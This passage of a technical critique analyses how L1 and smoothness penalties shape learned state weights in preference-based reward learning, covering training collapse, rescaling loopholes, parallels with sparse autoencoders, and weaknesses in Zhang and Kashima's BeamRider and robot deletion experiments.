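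A proximal step works on parameters, but state weights are outputs, so a designer could instead build the threshold into the network and set any raw output between −τ and τ to zero. The slope is also zero in that range, so a state whose raw output falls there can only get out if training on other states moves that output. A gate has a similar effect. The network produces an ordinary weight and an on-off switch, and the reward uses their product. Because a hard switch has no useful slope, training normally uses a smooth or random approximation of it.

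The easiest option is to finish training and then set every weight below some cutoff to zero. This has some theoretical support in linear regression, where Hebiri (2008), in *Regularization with the Smooth-Lasso procedure*, uses a threshold after fitting to recover the right set of predictors when there are more predictors than observations, under conditions that limit how strongly the predictors overlap. Those results don't extend to a neural network, where the cutoff has to be chosen by judgement.

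After choosing which weights to keep, the algorithm can reduce the bias by refitting them with a weaker penalty or none. In the four-weight example, refitting with no penalty gives (3, 0, 0, 0), which returns the large weight to its best fit. Hebiri describes a version called the relaxed lasso, which has one setting for how many coefficients to keep and another for how much to shrink them. The adaptive lasso instead gives each coefficient its own penalty strength.

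Zhang and Kashima don't need exact zeros because they rank states by absolute weight, and the ranking is the same whether the lowest values are 0 or 0.03. The smoothness penalty can change the ranking, but soft thresholding and ridge shrinkage preserve it when weights are independent, apart from the ties that L1 creates at zero.

### One critical state among four that don't matter

Zhang and Kashima add the smoothness penalty because L1 treats each state independently, but critical states are often consecutive. In BeamRider, for example, an enemy takes several steps to approach the player's ship.

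To see what the penalty does, consider a five-state segment in which the best fit is a single spike, z = (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). The algorithm minimises

½ Σ (wₜ − zₜ)² + λ₁ Σ |wₜ| + λ₂ Σ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)².

With λ₁ = 0.5 and no smoothness penalty, soft thresholding gives (0, 0, 2.5, 0, 0).

With λ₂ = 0.5 and no L1 penalty, setting the slope to zero gives one equation per state. For the first state it is w₁ + (w₁ − w₂) = 0, so w₂ = 2w₁. For the second it is w₂ + (w₂ − w₁) + (w₂ − w₃) = 0, so w₃ = 5w₁. The third state's neighbours have equal weights, so its equation is w₃ − 3 + 2(w₃ − w₂) = 0. Substituting for w₂ and w₃ gives 11w₁ = 3, and the solution is (0.27, 0.55, 1.36, 0.55, 0.27). The weights still add up to 3, but more than half of the total is now on states with no support in the data.

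With both penalties at 0.5, the solution is (0, 0.14, 0.93, 0.14, 0). L1 sets the outer weights to zero and lowers the rest. The critical state's weight is less than a third of its best-fit value, and its neighbours have small weights only because they are next to it.

Hebiri points out that, in linear regression, adding a smoothness penalty is equivalent to adding artificial observations to the data, one for each pair of neighbours, each recording that the difference between their coefficients is zero. If the weights really are equal, these observations are correct and don't distort the fit. For example, with a best fit of (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), the L1 and smoothness penalties together give 2.5 everywhere, the same as L1 alone. At a spike, the artificial observations linking it to its two neighbours are badly wrong, and the fit splits the error between them and the real data.

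Hebiri's method, the smooth lasso, has the same two penalties as Zhang and Kashima's objective. It addresses overlap between neighbouring predictors, and in simulations it selected the right predictors more reliably than the lasso, especially when neighbours were highly correlated. When two consecutive states always occur together, the smoothness penalty breaks the tie between their weights by making them equal, much as a ridge penalty would. *The Smooth-Lasso and other ℓ1+ℓ2-penalized methods* (2010) describes the target as a vector that is both sparse and smooth, as in some problems with financial time series. A spike does not fit this description because it is sparse but not smooth.

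### Do only states with critical neighbours keep their weights?

Zhang and Kashima make the stronger claim that, under the combined penalties, only states whose adjacent states are also critical have non-zero weights. The spike is a counterexample, because its middle state has by far the largest weight even though neither neighbour is critical, since both have a best fit of zero.

The claim also fails if "critical" means "having a non-zero weight". The neighbours do end up at 0.14 in the example above, but with a smaller spike, z = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the same penalty strengths, the solution is (0, 0, 0.17, 0, 0), where only the middle state has a non-zero weight.

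The smoothness penalty shrinks the weight of a lone state but never eliminates the state, again because of the slope near zero. When every weight is zero, all the differences between weights are zero, and a squared difference has zero slope there. A small first move away from zero therefore adds almost nothing to the smoothness penalty. The middle state gets a non-zero weight whenever its best fit exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as with L1 alone.

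A state does keep much more of its weight when its neighbours are also critical. With a best fit of (0, 3, 3, 3, 0), the penalised solution is (0.59, 1.68, 1.95, 1.68, 0.59). The middle state keeps a weight of 1.95, compared with 0.93 when it is the only critical state.

The smoothness penalty also raises the weights of irrelevant states near critical ones. Suppose two critical states have an irrelevant one between them, so that the best fit is (0, 3, 0, 3, 0). The penalized solution is (0.32, 1.14, 0.59, 1.14, 0.32), which gives the irrelevant middle state a weight of 0.59. In another segment, a lone state with a best fit of 1.5 would end up at 0.33. A ranking by absolute weight would put the irrelevant state above it, even though the data support only the lone state. The penalty also spreads weight to the states just before and after an event, which may contribute to the blurred starts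 of events that Zhang and Kashima observed in BeamRider.

The distortion from smoothing matters more than the bias from L1 when choosing which states to show a person. L1 shrinks every weight by a similar amount, so the same states still rank highest. Smoothing can change the ranking so that the uneventful states around a long event are chosen instead of a brief event.

### Penalties that keep edges sharp

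The smoothness penalty causes blurring because it squares the differences. If the weights have to rise from 0 to 3, a single jump gives a penalty of 3² = 9, while three steps of 1 give a penalty of 3. The penalty is smaller for gradual changes, so the solution contains ramps. With absolute differences, the penalty is 3 either way, so it doesn't favor ramps over jumps.

Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, penalise the absolute values of the coefficients and the absolute differences between successive ones. The fused lasso is designed for features with a natural order. It makes many neighbouring coefficients exactly equal, just as the lasso makes many coefficients exactly zero, so the coefficients form flat blocks with abrupt jumps between them. Friedman and colleagues apply it to DNA from two brain tumours to find stretches of the genome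 that have gained or lost copies.

Zhang and Kashima mention absolute differences and the Huber loss as alternatives to squared differences. The Huber loss is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. The version below equals d² when |d| ≤ 0.5 and |d| − 0.25 otherwise, where d is the difference, so for large differences it has the same slope as the absolute penalty. With all strengths set to 0.5, the best fit is again (0, 0, 3, 0, 0).

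| Penalty on differences | Weights without L1 | Weights with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2.5, 0, 0 |
| Squared | 0.27, 0.55, 1.36, 0.55, 0.27 | 0, 0.14, 0.93, 0.14, 0 |
| Absolute | 0.25, 0.25, 2, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0 |
| Huber | 0.17, 0.33, 2, 0.33, 0.17 | 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0 |

With absolute differences, the spike stays clearly separate, and its neighbours merge into flat blocks. Friedman and colleagues prove that the solution with L1 can be found here by soft thresholding the solution without it. In this example, that means subtracting 0.5 from 2 and 0.25 and stopping at zero, which gives the 1.5 and 0 in the last column. This method doesn't work for squared differences, where subtracting 0.5 from 1.36 gives 0.86 but the correct value is 0.93.

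Absolute differences also come closer to what Zhang and Kashima claim about critical neighbours. A lone state is now penalised for a jump on each side as soon as its weight leaves zero, so the weight stays at zero unless the state's best fit exceeds λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 1.5. In a run of k equally strong states, the penalty for the two jumps is spread over all k, so the threshold is λ₁ + 2λ₂/k, or 0.83 for three states. A best fit of 1 would therefore give a lone state a weight of zero but give each of three consecutive states a weight of 0.17. A strong enough lone state still keeps a nonzero weight, as the spike of 3 does.

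The Huber loss keeps large jumps sharp but behaves like the squared penalty for small differences. A lone state with a best fit of 1 keeps a weight of 0.17, the same as with squared differences. The Huber loss therefore suits tasks where a short event can be decisive, while absolute differences are better when an isolated weight is more likely to be noise.

Absolute differences are harder to optimise than squared ones. Friedman and colleagues show a fused lasso problem with 100 coefficients in which changing one coefficient at a time gets stuck. Two neighbouring coefficients stop at −0.69, although the best value for both is −1.05, because moving either one alone would add a penalty for the difference between them that outweighs the gain. They solve this by letting the algorithm move neighbouring coefficients together. Hebiri chose squared differences partly because they are easier to optimise,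 although they don't make neighbouring coefficients exactly equal. Gradient steps change all of a network's weights at once, so training shouldn't get stuck in quite this way. But it will rarely make neighbouring weights exactly equal, for the same reasons it rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

Zhang and Kashima write that the best choice depends on the structure of the true reward and that practitioners should find it by experiment. They use squared differences for illustration. In BeamRider, an enemy approaches gradually, which favours a smooth rise in the weights, but a missile hits the ship at one particular moment, so no single penalty on differences suits both events equally well.

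The weighting network tends to give consecutive game frames similar weights even when λ₂ is zero, because the frames usually look alike and so have similar representations. As confirmation that the smoothness penalty works, Zhang and Kashima present a heatmap of state weights from 60 BeamRider segments, in which many consecutive states have similar weights. Part of that pattern could come from the similarity of the frames. A second heatmap, from a model trained with λ₂ = 0, would show how much the penalty adds.

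## How training can defeat the penalties

The calculations so far changed only the state weights and held θ and the representations fixed. Training changes all three at once, and the penalties can fail in two opposite ways. Nearly all the weights can collapse to zero before the model has learned anything, or the weights can shrink while θ or the representations grow to compensate. The second failure lowers the penalty without reducing any state's effect on the return.

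### Collapse at the start of training

When Zhang and Kashima trained from scratch on the full objective in preliminary experiments, the weights of most states collapsed to almost zero. They suggest this happened because networks start with small random parameters, so the first weights are all close to zero and the penalties keep them there. To prevent this, they used a warm-up that raises λ₁ and λ₂ linearly from small values. The model can fit the preferences freely at first, and the growing penalties later force it to drop the contributions of some states.

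A state's reward is wu, where w is its weight and u = θᵀφ(s). Small initial weights can't fully explain collapse, because the difficulty arises from learning u as well. If θ and the representations were fixed and each weight were a free number, the penalised loss would be convex, and training could reach an equally good solution from any starting point. Zhang and Kashima don't derive a condition for collapse, but one follows from their objective.

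If a state occurs once, in the segment the judge prefers, the loss falls at some rate g as the state's reward rises. For a single comparison, g is 1 − P, which is 0.5 when the model still rates the two segments equally and is never more than 1. By the same comparison of slopes as before, w moves away from zero only if g|u| exceeds λ₁.

Early in training, u is probably small too, because θ and φ(s) start from small random numbers. If u is 0.05, the loss falls at a rate of only 0.05 even with g = 1. A penalty strength of 0.1 outweighs this and drives the weight to zero, while a strength of 0.001 does not.

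A small weight w also keeps u small, since the loss falls at a rate of g|w| as u grows. The warm-up works by giving u time to grow. If w and u both start at 0.05, with g = 0.5 and a gradient step size of 0.1, then at λ₁ = 0.1, w reaches zero after about seven steps, when u has grown only to 0.06. At λ₁ = 0.001, both grow by about 5% per step at first, and each speeds up the other's growth. Once both have reached 1, P is 0.73 and g is 0.27, so g|u| is well above even a λ₁ of 0.1.

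Real data make collapse easier than this example suggests. Suppose states of a certain kind appear in the preferred segment 60% of the time and in the other segment 40% of the time. Their effects on the loss mostly cancel, so the average g at the start is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. The L1 penalty counts every appearance in full, so it doesn't cancel. With u at 0.05, even λ₁ = 0.01 would be enough to cause collapse.

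The smoothness penalty probably contributes little, because its slope is zero when all the weights are zero. Zhang and Kashima warmed up both penalties together, so it is unclear whether λ₂ needed the warm-up.

The weights could also start at 1, for example by setting the constant term in the weighting network's last layer. The model would then begin as the standard one, with every state counting in full. In the two-number example with λ₁ = 0.1, u grows from 0.05 to 0.24 in four steps, which is enough for the loss to outweigh the penalty, and w falls only to 0.98. Zhang and Kashima don't report trying this. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in networks that build each parameter as a product of several factors. Products that started too close to zero never changed during training, so they chose starting values away from zero.

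Raiman and Sidor (2015) used warm-up for this kind of penalty before Zhang and Kashima did. In *Occam's Gates*, they trained networks that read a text word by word and multiply each word's vector by a gate between 0 and 1, and they penalised the sum of the gates. They noted that if the penalty is applied too early, closing every gate is a locally optimal solution. Increasing the penalty linearly instead of keeping it constant improved results by 1% in classifying the sentiment of film reviews and improved recall by 7% in recognising paraphrases.

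Warm-up doesn't always prevent collapse. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) describes a network trained with an L1 strength that rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data. Afterwards, 41.7% of the hidden units were permanently inactive on one image dataset and 90.6% on another. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that units in language models become inactive very early under an L1 penalty, so its researchers tried training for 5,000 steps without the penalty, then raising it linearly over the next 5,000. These figures count hidden units, so they don't apply directly to state weights. But a state weight must still satisfy g|u| > λ₁ at the final strength, and a warm-up can only improve the chance that u is large enough by then.

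### Smaller weights with the same rewards

As u grows, w can shrink without changing the reward. In the earlier example, where A = (s1, s2, s3) and B = (s2, s2, s3), two changes leave every reward the same.

| Change | Weights of s1, s2, s3 | Sum of absolute weights in A and B | P(A ≻ B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Multiply θ by 10, divide all weights by 10 | 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
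| Multiply φ(s1) by 20, divide w(s1) by 20 | 0.045, 0.1, 0 | 0.345 | 0.87 |

Because R(s) = w(s)θᵀφ(s), multiplying θ by 10 and dividing every w(s) by 10 leaves the rewards unchanged. It also cuts the L1 penalty tenfold and the smoothness penalty, which squares the differences between weights, a hundredfold. Repeating the change cuts both again, so the objective has no minimum, and its value can get as close as one likes to the loss without any penalty. Zhang and Kashima don't discuss this.

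Training doesn't fully exchange a smaller w for a larger u, because gradient steps make the exchange gradually. For a single product wu with no penalty, the difference u² − w² stays constant under very small gradient steps. With an L1 penalty on w alone, the difference grows at a rate of 2λ₁|w|. Training therefore drifts towards a large u and a small w, but more and more slowly as w shrinks.

Zhang and Kashima mention no limit on the length of θ or φ(s) and no weight decay (a ridge penalty on a network's parameters), though an implementation could include either. Without a fixed scale, the small weights in their results are even weaker evidence of sparsity, because a model with weights ten times larger and θ ten times shorter would give the same rewards.

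Rescaling θ preserves the ranking of states by absolute weight, but rescaling one state's representation may not. In the last row of the table, s2 ranks above s1, although s1's reward is 18 times as large in absolute value. The L1 penalty is also lower than in the first row, so the objective favours the version with the reversed ranking.

The weighting network can make this exchange because it takes φ(s) as input, so it can learn to give long vectors small weights. This only requires that states needing different weights keep different representations. The lengths for similar states tend to change together, so the encoder can't set each one freely, but the judge's answers don't constrain them at all. The ranking by |w| therefore depends on the network design, the random starting values and the length of training as well as on the preferences. It could still pick out useful states, but that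 has to be tested on actual tasks.

### Fixing the scale, and what it costs

One remedy is to rescale θ and every φ(s) to length 1. Then u is the cosine of the angle between them, and neither vector can grow. In the example, the rewards stay the same if the weights become 4.02, 0.32 and 0, so s1 ranks first again.

Training can still change the directions of the representations. Turning φ(s1) until it lines up with θ raises u from 0.45 to 1, and the weight of s1 can then fall from 4.02 to 1.8, which is its reward. The L1 penalty favours this for every state. If all the representations pointed along θ or directly away from it, |w(s)| would equal |R(s)|, and ranking states by weight would be the same as ranking them by the size of their reward, which Zhang and Kashima use as a baseline that their weights are supposed to beat. Training can't align the representations completely, since the weighting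 network needs some difference between them to assign different weights, but small differences in direction could be enough.

A second remedy is to penalise the product |w(s)θᵀφ(s)|, which stays the same when one factor shrinks and another grows to compensate. But this penalises the reward itself, so w(s) no longer has a separate meaning. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the penalty, although it doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. A compromise is to penalise |w(s)| times the lengths of θ and φ(s). For s1 this gives 4.02, the same as fixing both lengths at 1, and training can turn the representations just as freely as it can with fixed lengths.

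Weight decay penalizes growth in θ but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the objective in the example includes 0.001 times the squared length of θ, with λ₁ = 0.1. Making θ about 3.1 times longer and the weights 3.1 times smaller then minimizes the total penalty while keeping the rewards the same. The final scale depends on the strengths of both penalties, so changing λ₁ changes the scale as well as the sparsity. The decay must also cover the encoder, or the representations will grow instead of θ. Even then, it limits their length only indirectly, because it penalizes the encoder's parameters and not the length of each φ(s).

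### When ridge penalties act like L1

In one special case, ridge penalties on the factors produce exactly an L1 penalty on their product. For any two numbers a and b,

(|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0, so ½(a² + b²) ≥ |ab|.

The ridge penalty (a² + b²)/2 is always at least |ab|, and the two are equal when |a| = |b|. For example, a reward of 1.8 has a penalty of 2.4 when written as 0.9 × 2, and 200 when written as 0.09 × 20. The penalty is lowest, at 1.8, when the reward is split evenly as about 1.34 × 1.34. Therefore, if both factors are free to vary, minimising the loss plus (λ/2)(a² + b²) gives the same product as minimising the loss plus λ|ab|.

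In *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, Hoff (2016) uses this equivalence to fit the lasso using only ridge regressions. He writes each coefficient as a product of two factors, holds one set of factors fixed while fitting the other, and then swaps them. On 100 simulated datasets, the method reached essentially the same solutions as two established algorithms. It can get stuck in a way similar to collapse, because a factor set to exactly zero stays at zero in every later round. The point where both factors are zero also has zero slope, even when it isn't a minimum. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) extend the equivalence to general differentiable losses, including those of neural networks, so an L1 problem can be solved with ordinary gradient steps.

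State weights don't meet the condition that each product has two factors of its own, because every reward R(s) = w(s)θᵀφ(s) uses the same θ. For example, two states might have rewards r₁ = w₁t and r₂ = w₂t, where t is shared. Splitting both rewards evenly between their factors would require |w₁| = |t| = |w₂|, which is possible only if |r₁| = |r₂|. Minimising ½(w₁² + w₂² + t²) over t with the rewards fixed gives √(r₁² + r₂²) instead of |r₁| + |r₂|.

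This is the group lasso penalty, which drops a group as a whole. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for groups of network parameters that share a gate in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, and use it to remove whole structures such as filters. The penalty is of little use for choosing states within a group. With rewards of 1.8 and −0.1, removing the second lowers the group penalty by only 0.003, compared with 0.1 for an L1 penalty. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes a related effect in ordinary networks, where weight decay favours solutions with few active neurons, which isn't the same as few important states.

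Adding weight decay would leave the L1 penalty on w in place. If each state had its own free u with a ridge penalty, the inequality above would no longer describe the combined penalty. Minimising λ₁|w| + (μ/2)u² for a fixed reward r = wu gives a penalty proportional to |r| to the power 2/3. This penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so a reward of zero is a local minimum however strongly the data favour another value. With weight decay, the weights could therefore no longer shrink without incurring a penalty elsewhere, but collapse would be harder to escape, and a warm-up or a good starting point would matter more.

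### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

The same exchange is possible in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inside of language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector of a model's internal activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, with only a few non-zero coefficients. Training minimises the approximation error plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate would reduce the penalty as far as one likes, without changing the approximation or the number of non-zero coefficients. They therefore fix the length of every direction at 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes doing this by rescaling the directions after each training step.

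Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had kept the length of each direction fixed, but in *Circuits Updates* (2024) they let the lengths vary and penalised each coefficient times the length of its direction. They believed this was the most important of several changes to their method, though they had not tested every change separately. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) calls this a reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, because rescaling can't lower it.

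Warm-up is also common when training sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's 2024 method raised the penalty strength linearly from zero over the first 5% of training, and fewer than 1% of the directions were unused at the end. The version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) increases the penalty throughout training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, increases it over the first third.

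Closing the loophole brings back the bias of L1, because training can now lower the penalty only by shrinking the approximation. To limit this bias, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one part of the network to select directions and another to set their coefficients, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first part.

Fixing lengths works better for autoencoders than it would for state weights. An autoencoder has to reproduce a given vector, so once the length of a direction is fixed, a larger coefficient has a clear meaning. *PhysSAE* (2026) relies on this when it interprets the coefficient as the strength of a direction. In preference learning, the encoder has no given vector to reproduce and learns φ(s) only from comparisons of whole returns. An autoencoder also has one length per direction, shared by all inputs, whereas each state's representation has its own length.

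*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that a coefficient of 1 may not represent equally large effects in two different autoencoders. State weights have the same scale problem, so a cutoff such as |w| > 0.5 can't be carried over from one trained reward model to another.

### Choosing the penalty strengths

Zhang and Kashima try three strengths for each penalty, keep those that give the best predictions on the held-out 10% of preferences, and then train again on all the preferences. This is a sensible way to avoid a penalty that damages the reward function, but it doesn't test whether the weights mark the right states. All three versions in the table above predict the same answers, so they would get the same score, including the one that ranks s2 above s1.

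The held-out preferences are also an easy test. For each task, Zhang and Kashima draw 5,000 pairs from a pool of 750 segments, so each segment appears in about 13 pairs on average. Almost every held-out pair therefore consists of segments that also appear in training pairs. A model could do well by memorising a return for each segment, even if it assigned that return to the wrong states. Holding out whole trajectories would be a stricter test of prediction, but it still wouldn't test whether the model had found the states that matter.

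If θ and the representations can grow freely, choosing the penalty strength by held-out accuracy may not be very informative about sparsity. The model can offset a stronger penalty by rescaling, so different strengths may score almost the same. With 500 held-out pairs and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the strength that scores highest could do so by chance.

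Researchers often don't rely on the training objective to choose an autoencoder's penalty strength. Anthropic's researchers note that losses at different penalty strengths are not comparable, and they pick the strength that gives the most useful directions for later analysis. *SynthSAEBench* instead adjusts the strength during training until the average number of non-zero coefficients reaches a target. However, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect target leads an autoencoder to learn incorrect directions. A target for state weights would also require a fixed scale and a rule for what counts as zero.

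An easy check would be to train the reward model several times at each penalty strength, from different random starting values, and compare how the runs rank the states by importance. If the runs predict held-out preferences equally well but rank the states differently, the preferences do not determine which states are important. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence that they do, because runs with the same network design could share the same bias.

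## Experiments on whether the learned weights mark important states

Zhang and Kashima tested their method on 17 datasets of recorded behaviour. Nine come from the Atari games BeamRider, Enduro, Hero, Pong, Seaquest, Alien, Boxing, Assault and BattleZone. The other eight come from D4RL, a popular set of benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, and cover four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Halfcheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Each robot has a "medium" dataset, which a moderately good agent produced, and an "expert" dataset of demonstrations.

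### A simulated judge

For each dataset, Zhang and Kashima sampled 250 trajectories, cut three 60-step segments from each, and drew 5,000 random pairs from the resulting 750 segments. They simulated three answers per pair by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true returns, which gave 15,000 answers per task. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per human answer, so people would need 12 to 21 hours per task. In the Atari games, Zhang and Kashima masked the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it.

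The simulated answers fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the experiments show how the method performs when its theory of preference is correct. They can't show whether people attend to a few moments. In the robot tasks, the simulated judge doesn't either, because nearly every step adds to the true reward and one second of running adds about as much as the next. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the true reward for Hopper as 1 for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Halfcheetah's reward is its speed minus a penalty for effort.

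The assumption that only a few states matter fits BeamRider much better, because points come mostly from destroying enemies. Zhang and Kashima inspected the BeamRider weights by eye but ran their quantitative test of importance only on the robots.

### Sixty states from BeamRider

The middle half of the weights lay within ±0.1 in both the 750 training segments and 750 new ones. Since the scale of the weights is arbitrary, it is more informative to check which states got large weights.

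Zhang and Kashima took 60 segments from the first ten BeamRider trajectories, half of them used in training and half new. From each segment they picked the state with the largest absolute weight, examined it with the states just before and after it, and sorted the results into ten categories. The percentages they report correspond to these counts.

| What the frames show | States | Zhang and Kashima's verdict |
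|---|---|---|
| The agent's ship is destroyed | 15 | Critical |
| The agent has fired with enemies present | 10 | Critical |
| Enemies approach | 7 | Critical |
| An enemy is destroyed | 7 | Critical |
| Enemies and enemy missiles approach | 2 | Critical |
| The agent has fired among enemies and missiles | 2 | Critical |
| An enemy is destroyed among enemies and missiles | 2 | Critical |
| The ship flies through open space | 7 | Not critical |
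| The screen flickers and nothing else happens | 5 | Not critical |
| The agent has fired in open space | 3 | Not critical |

They judged 45 of the 60 states (75%) critical. Their figure of 74.8% comes from adding rounded percentages. If the 60 states were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 86%, but it should be somewhat wider because the segments come from only ten trajectories.

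It's hard to say whether 45 is a good result without a baseline. Any state with an approaching enemy counts as critical, so if enemies were on screen 60% of the time, random selection would get about 36 out of 60. The study's authors also judged the states themselves, knowing that every one had a large weight, and they made up the categories after seeing the frames. A fairer test would mix high-weight, low-weight and random states and ask people who don't know which is which to judge them.

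The selection rule may also have made the method look worse than it is. Every segment had to contribute a state, even if the ship spent all 60 steps in open space, so some of the ten open-space states may come from segments in which nothing happened. Taking the 60 largest weights across all segments would avoid this. But the weights do seem inconsistent on open-space scenes. Zhang and Kashima show a missile launch in open space as their example of a weight close to zero, yet the same kind of launch had the largest weight in three segments.

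The most common category, losing a ship, is odd given how the labels were made. Losing a ship takes no points away in BeamRider, so it affects the simulated judge only indirectly, for example because the agent can't score until the next ship appears. A large weight there could reflect that indirect effect, or it could be a mistake. The screen flickers both when an enemy blows up and when the agent's own ship does, which is how Zhang and Kashima explain the five flicker states. Kalra and Brown's tree seems not to have distinguished these two events. If the reward network didn't either, it might be rewarding the agent for losing ships, and the absolute weights would look the same either way. Printing the learned reward next to each state would show whether it does, but Zhang and Kashima don't give the rewards.

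They draw two lessons from the inspection. One is the flicker, and the other is that the model places the start of an event too late. When the agent loses a ship, the large weight falls on the state where the count of remaining lives drops, but they would prefer it to fall on the state where the missile hits. Smoothing blurs the start of such events, and the comparisons also give little help in locating it. The hit and the drop in lives almost always occur in the same segment, and a segment's return doesn't depend on the order of its states, so rewarding either one explains the answers equally well.

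A developer would want to find faults like these, and looking at 60 states was enough to suggest them. This is probably the study's best evidence that the weights are useful in practice.

### Deleting states from expert demonstrations

Zhang and Kashima also wanted a number for how well the weights identify important states. Their deletion test, which measures whether states are necessary for the task, works as follows:

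1. Rank all the state-action pairs in the expert demonstrations by the absolute weight of the state.
2. Delete the top 10%.
3. Train a new agent on the rest by behavioural cloning.
4. Run the agent in the simulator and record its return.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and 40% deleted.

A better ranking should cause a larger drop in return for the same amount of deleted data. The test uses behavioural cloning because that method ignores rewards, so faults in the learned reward function can't affect the result directly. It uses expert demonstrations because ordinary trajectories contain mistakes, and deleting a mistake could improve the agent. The Atari data contain no expert demonstrations, so the test covers only the four robots.

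The experiments compare choosing what to delete by state weight, by the absolute value of the learned reward, and at random. The figure caption and the main text are inconsistent about the second method.

| Robot | Random | Absolute reward, in the text | Absolute reward, in the caption | State weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | No loss | Little effect | Effective | Large drop at 10% |
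| Walker2d | No loss | Little effect | Effective | Large drop at 10% |
| Hopper | No loss | Effective only after 20% | Not effective | Large drop at 10% |
| Ant | About 10% loss at 40% | Not discussed | Not effective | Drop |

"Effective" means that deleting the states hurts the agent's performance. According to both the caption and the text, deleting states by weight hurts performance on all four robots, while deleting random states has almost no effect. The caption and the text contradict each other about absolute reward on Halfcheetah and Walker2d.

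The text suggests that absolute reward has a weak effect because states with large rewards represent the task's completion and aren't part of the decisions that lead there. That makes sense for the goal of a maze, but less so for running robots, which earn reward for speed at every step and have no final state to reach.

A simpler explanation is that the absolute value of the reward is a poor way to rank states. Suppose three states have learned rewards of 4, 5 and 6, so the third ranks first. Subtracting 6 from every reward gives −2, −1 and 0, and the first state now ranks first. Both sets of rewards predict the same preferences when segments have equal length, as they do here, so the comparisons alone don't determine the ranking. Zhang and Kashima mention no step that fixes the constant added to the rewards. Beating this baseline is therefore not very strong evidence that the weights mark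 important states.

### Importance or coverage

Deleting the states with the largest weights clearly damages the agent, but deleting them might do so even if they were no more important than other states.

A robot's stride might have ten phases, with 1,000 recorded examples of each. Deleting 40% of the data at random leaves about 600 examples of every phase, and the agent can still learn the whole stride. But the weighting network gives similar weights to similar states, so the top 10% could consist of a single phase. Deleting it would leave the agent with no examples of how to act in a phase it enters on every stride, and it might fall. The same could happen if any other phase were deleted, even one chosen at random.

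So a large drop may show only that the ranking puts similar states together. For the same reason, the harmlessness of random deletion doesn't support Zhang and Kashima's conclusion that randomly chosen states are likely to be irrelevant. Every phase in the example is essential, yet random deletion does no harm because each deleted state has hundreds of near-copies. They are right that, on three of the robots, the random-deletion result rules out having 40% less data as the cause of the agent's worse performance.

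*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed a related problem for image classifiers with a test called remove and retrain. The test blanks out the pixels in each image that supposedly matter most to the classifier, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures the fall in accuracy. Retraining matters because a classifier that has never seen blanked-out images might fail on them just because they look strange, and accuracy did fall much further without retraining.

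That test alters both the training images and the test images, so the new classifier is tested on the kind of image it learned from. Deleting states from demonstrations changes only the training data. The simulator still puts the robot into the deleted states, so the new agent has to act in situations unlike any it learned from, and retraining doesn't solve the problem.

Even for images, the shape of the deleted region affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the mask's shape may confound drops in accuracy, and that the underlying problem extends to other tests that delete or alter inputs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), one of the proposed methods for ranking pixels did slightly worse on remove and retrain than two rivals with smoother importance maps. Smoothing the method's maps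 brought it level with them, although smoothing adds no information about which pixels matter. A smoothness penalty on state weights might improve the deletion test score in the same way.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The learned reward is also a function of the state representation, so deleting states by absolute reward should remove clusters of similar states too. If the main text is right, this had little effect on Halfcheetah and Walker2d, so clustering alone isn't enough to damage the agent. But the caption contradicts the text, and clustering could explain the result on those two robots if the caption is correct. The main conclusion therefore depends on which one is right.

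A more direct control would be to rank the states with an untrained weighting network, whose outputs also vary smoothly with the state but contain nothing learned from preferences. If deleting the 10% of states it ranks highest hurt the agent as much as deleting those the trained network ranks highest, the test would give no evidence that the trained weights reflect preferences. Another useful control would be to train the same model with both penalties set to zero. Zhang and Kashima report no version without the L1 penalty, the smoothness penalty or both, so even if the weights find important states, we can't tell whether sparsity is the reason.

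It would also help to know where in the trajectories the deleted steps come from. A robot that starts from rest passes through some unusual states before it reaches full speed. These states might make up only a few percent of the data, and they might easily get unusual weights, so deleting the top 10% of steps could remove most of them. An agent that couldn't get through these states would never run, but a developer would learn little from them about what the judge preferred.

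A researcher could also avoid deletion by taking a fully trained agent and forcing it to act at random in the states with the largest weights, then doing the same in an equal number of randomly chosen states. This is close to how Grushin and colleagues measure true criticality. The agent would have learned what to do in every state, so a larger drop in performance for the high-weight states couldn't come from gaps in its training data.

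### Agents trained on the learned rewards

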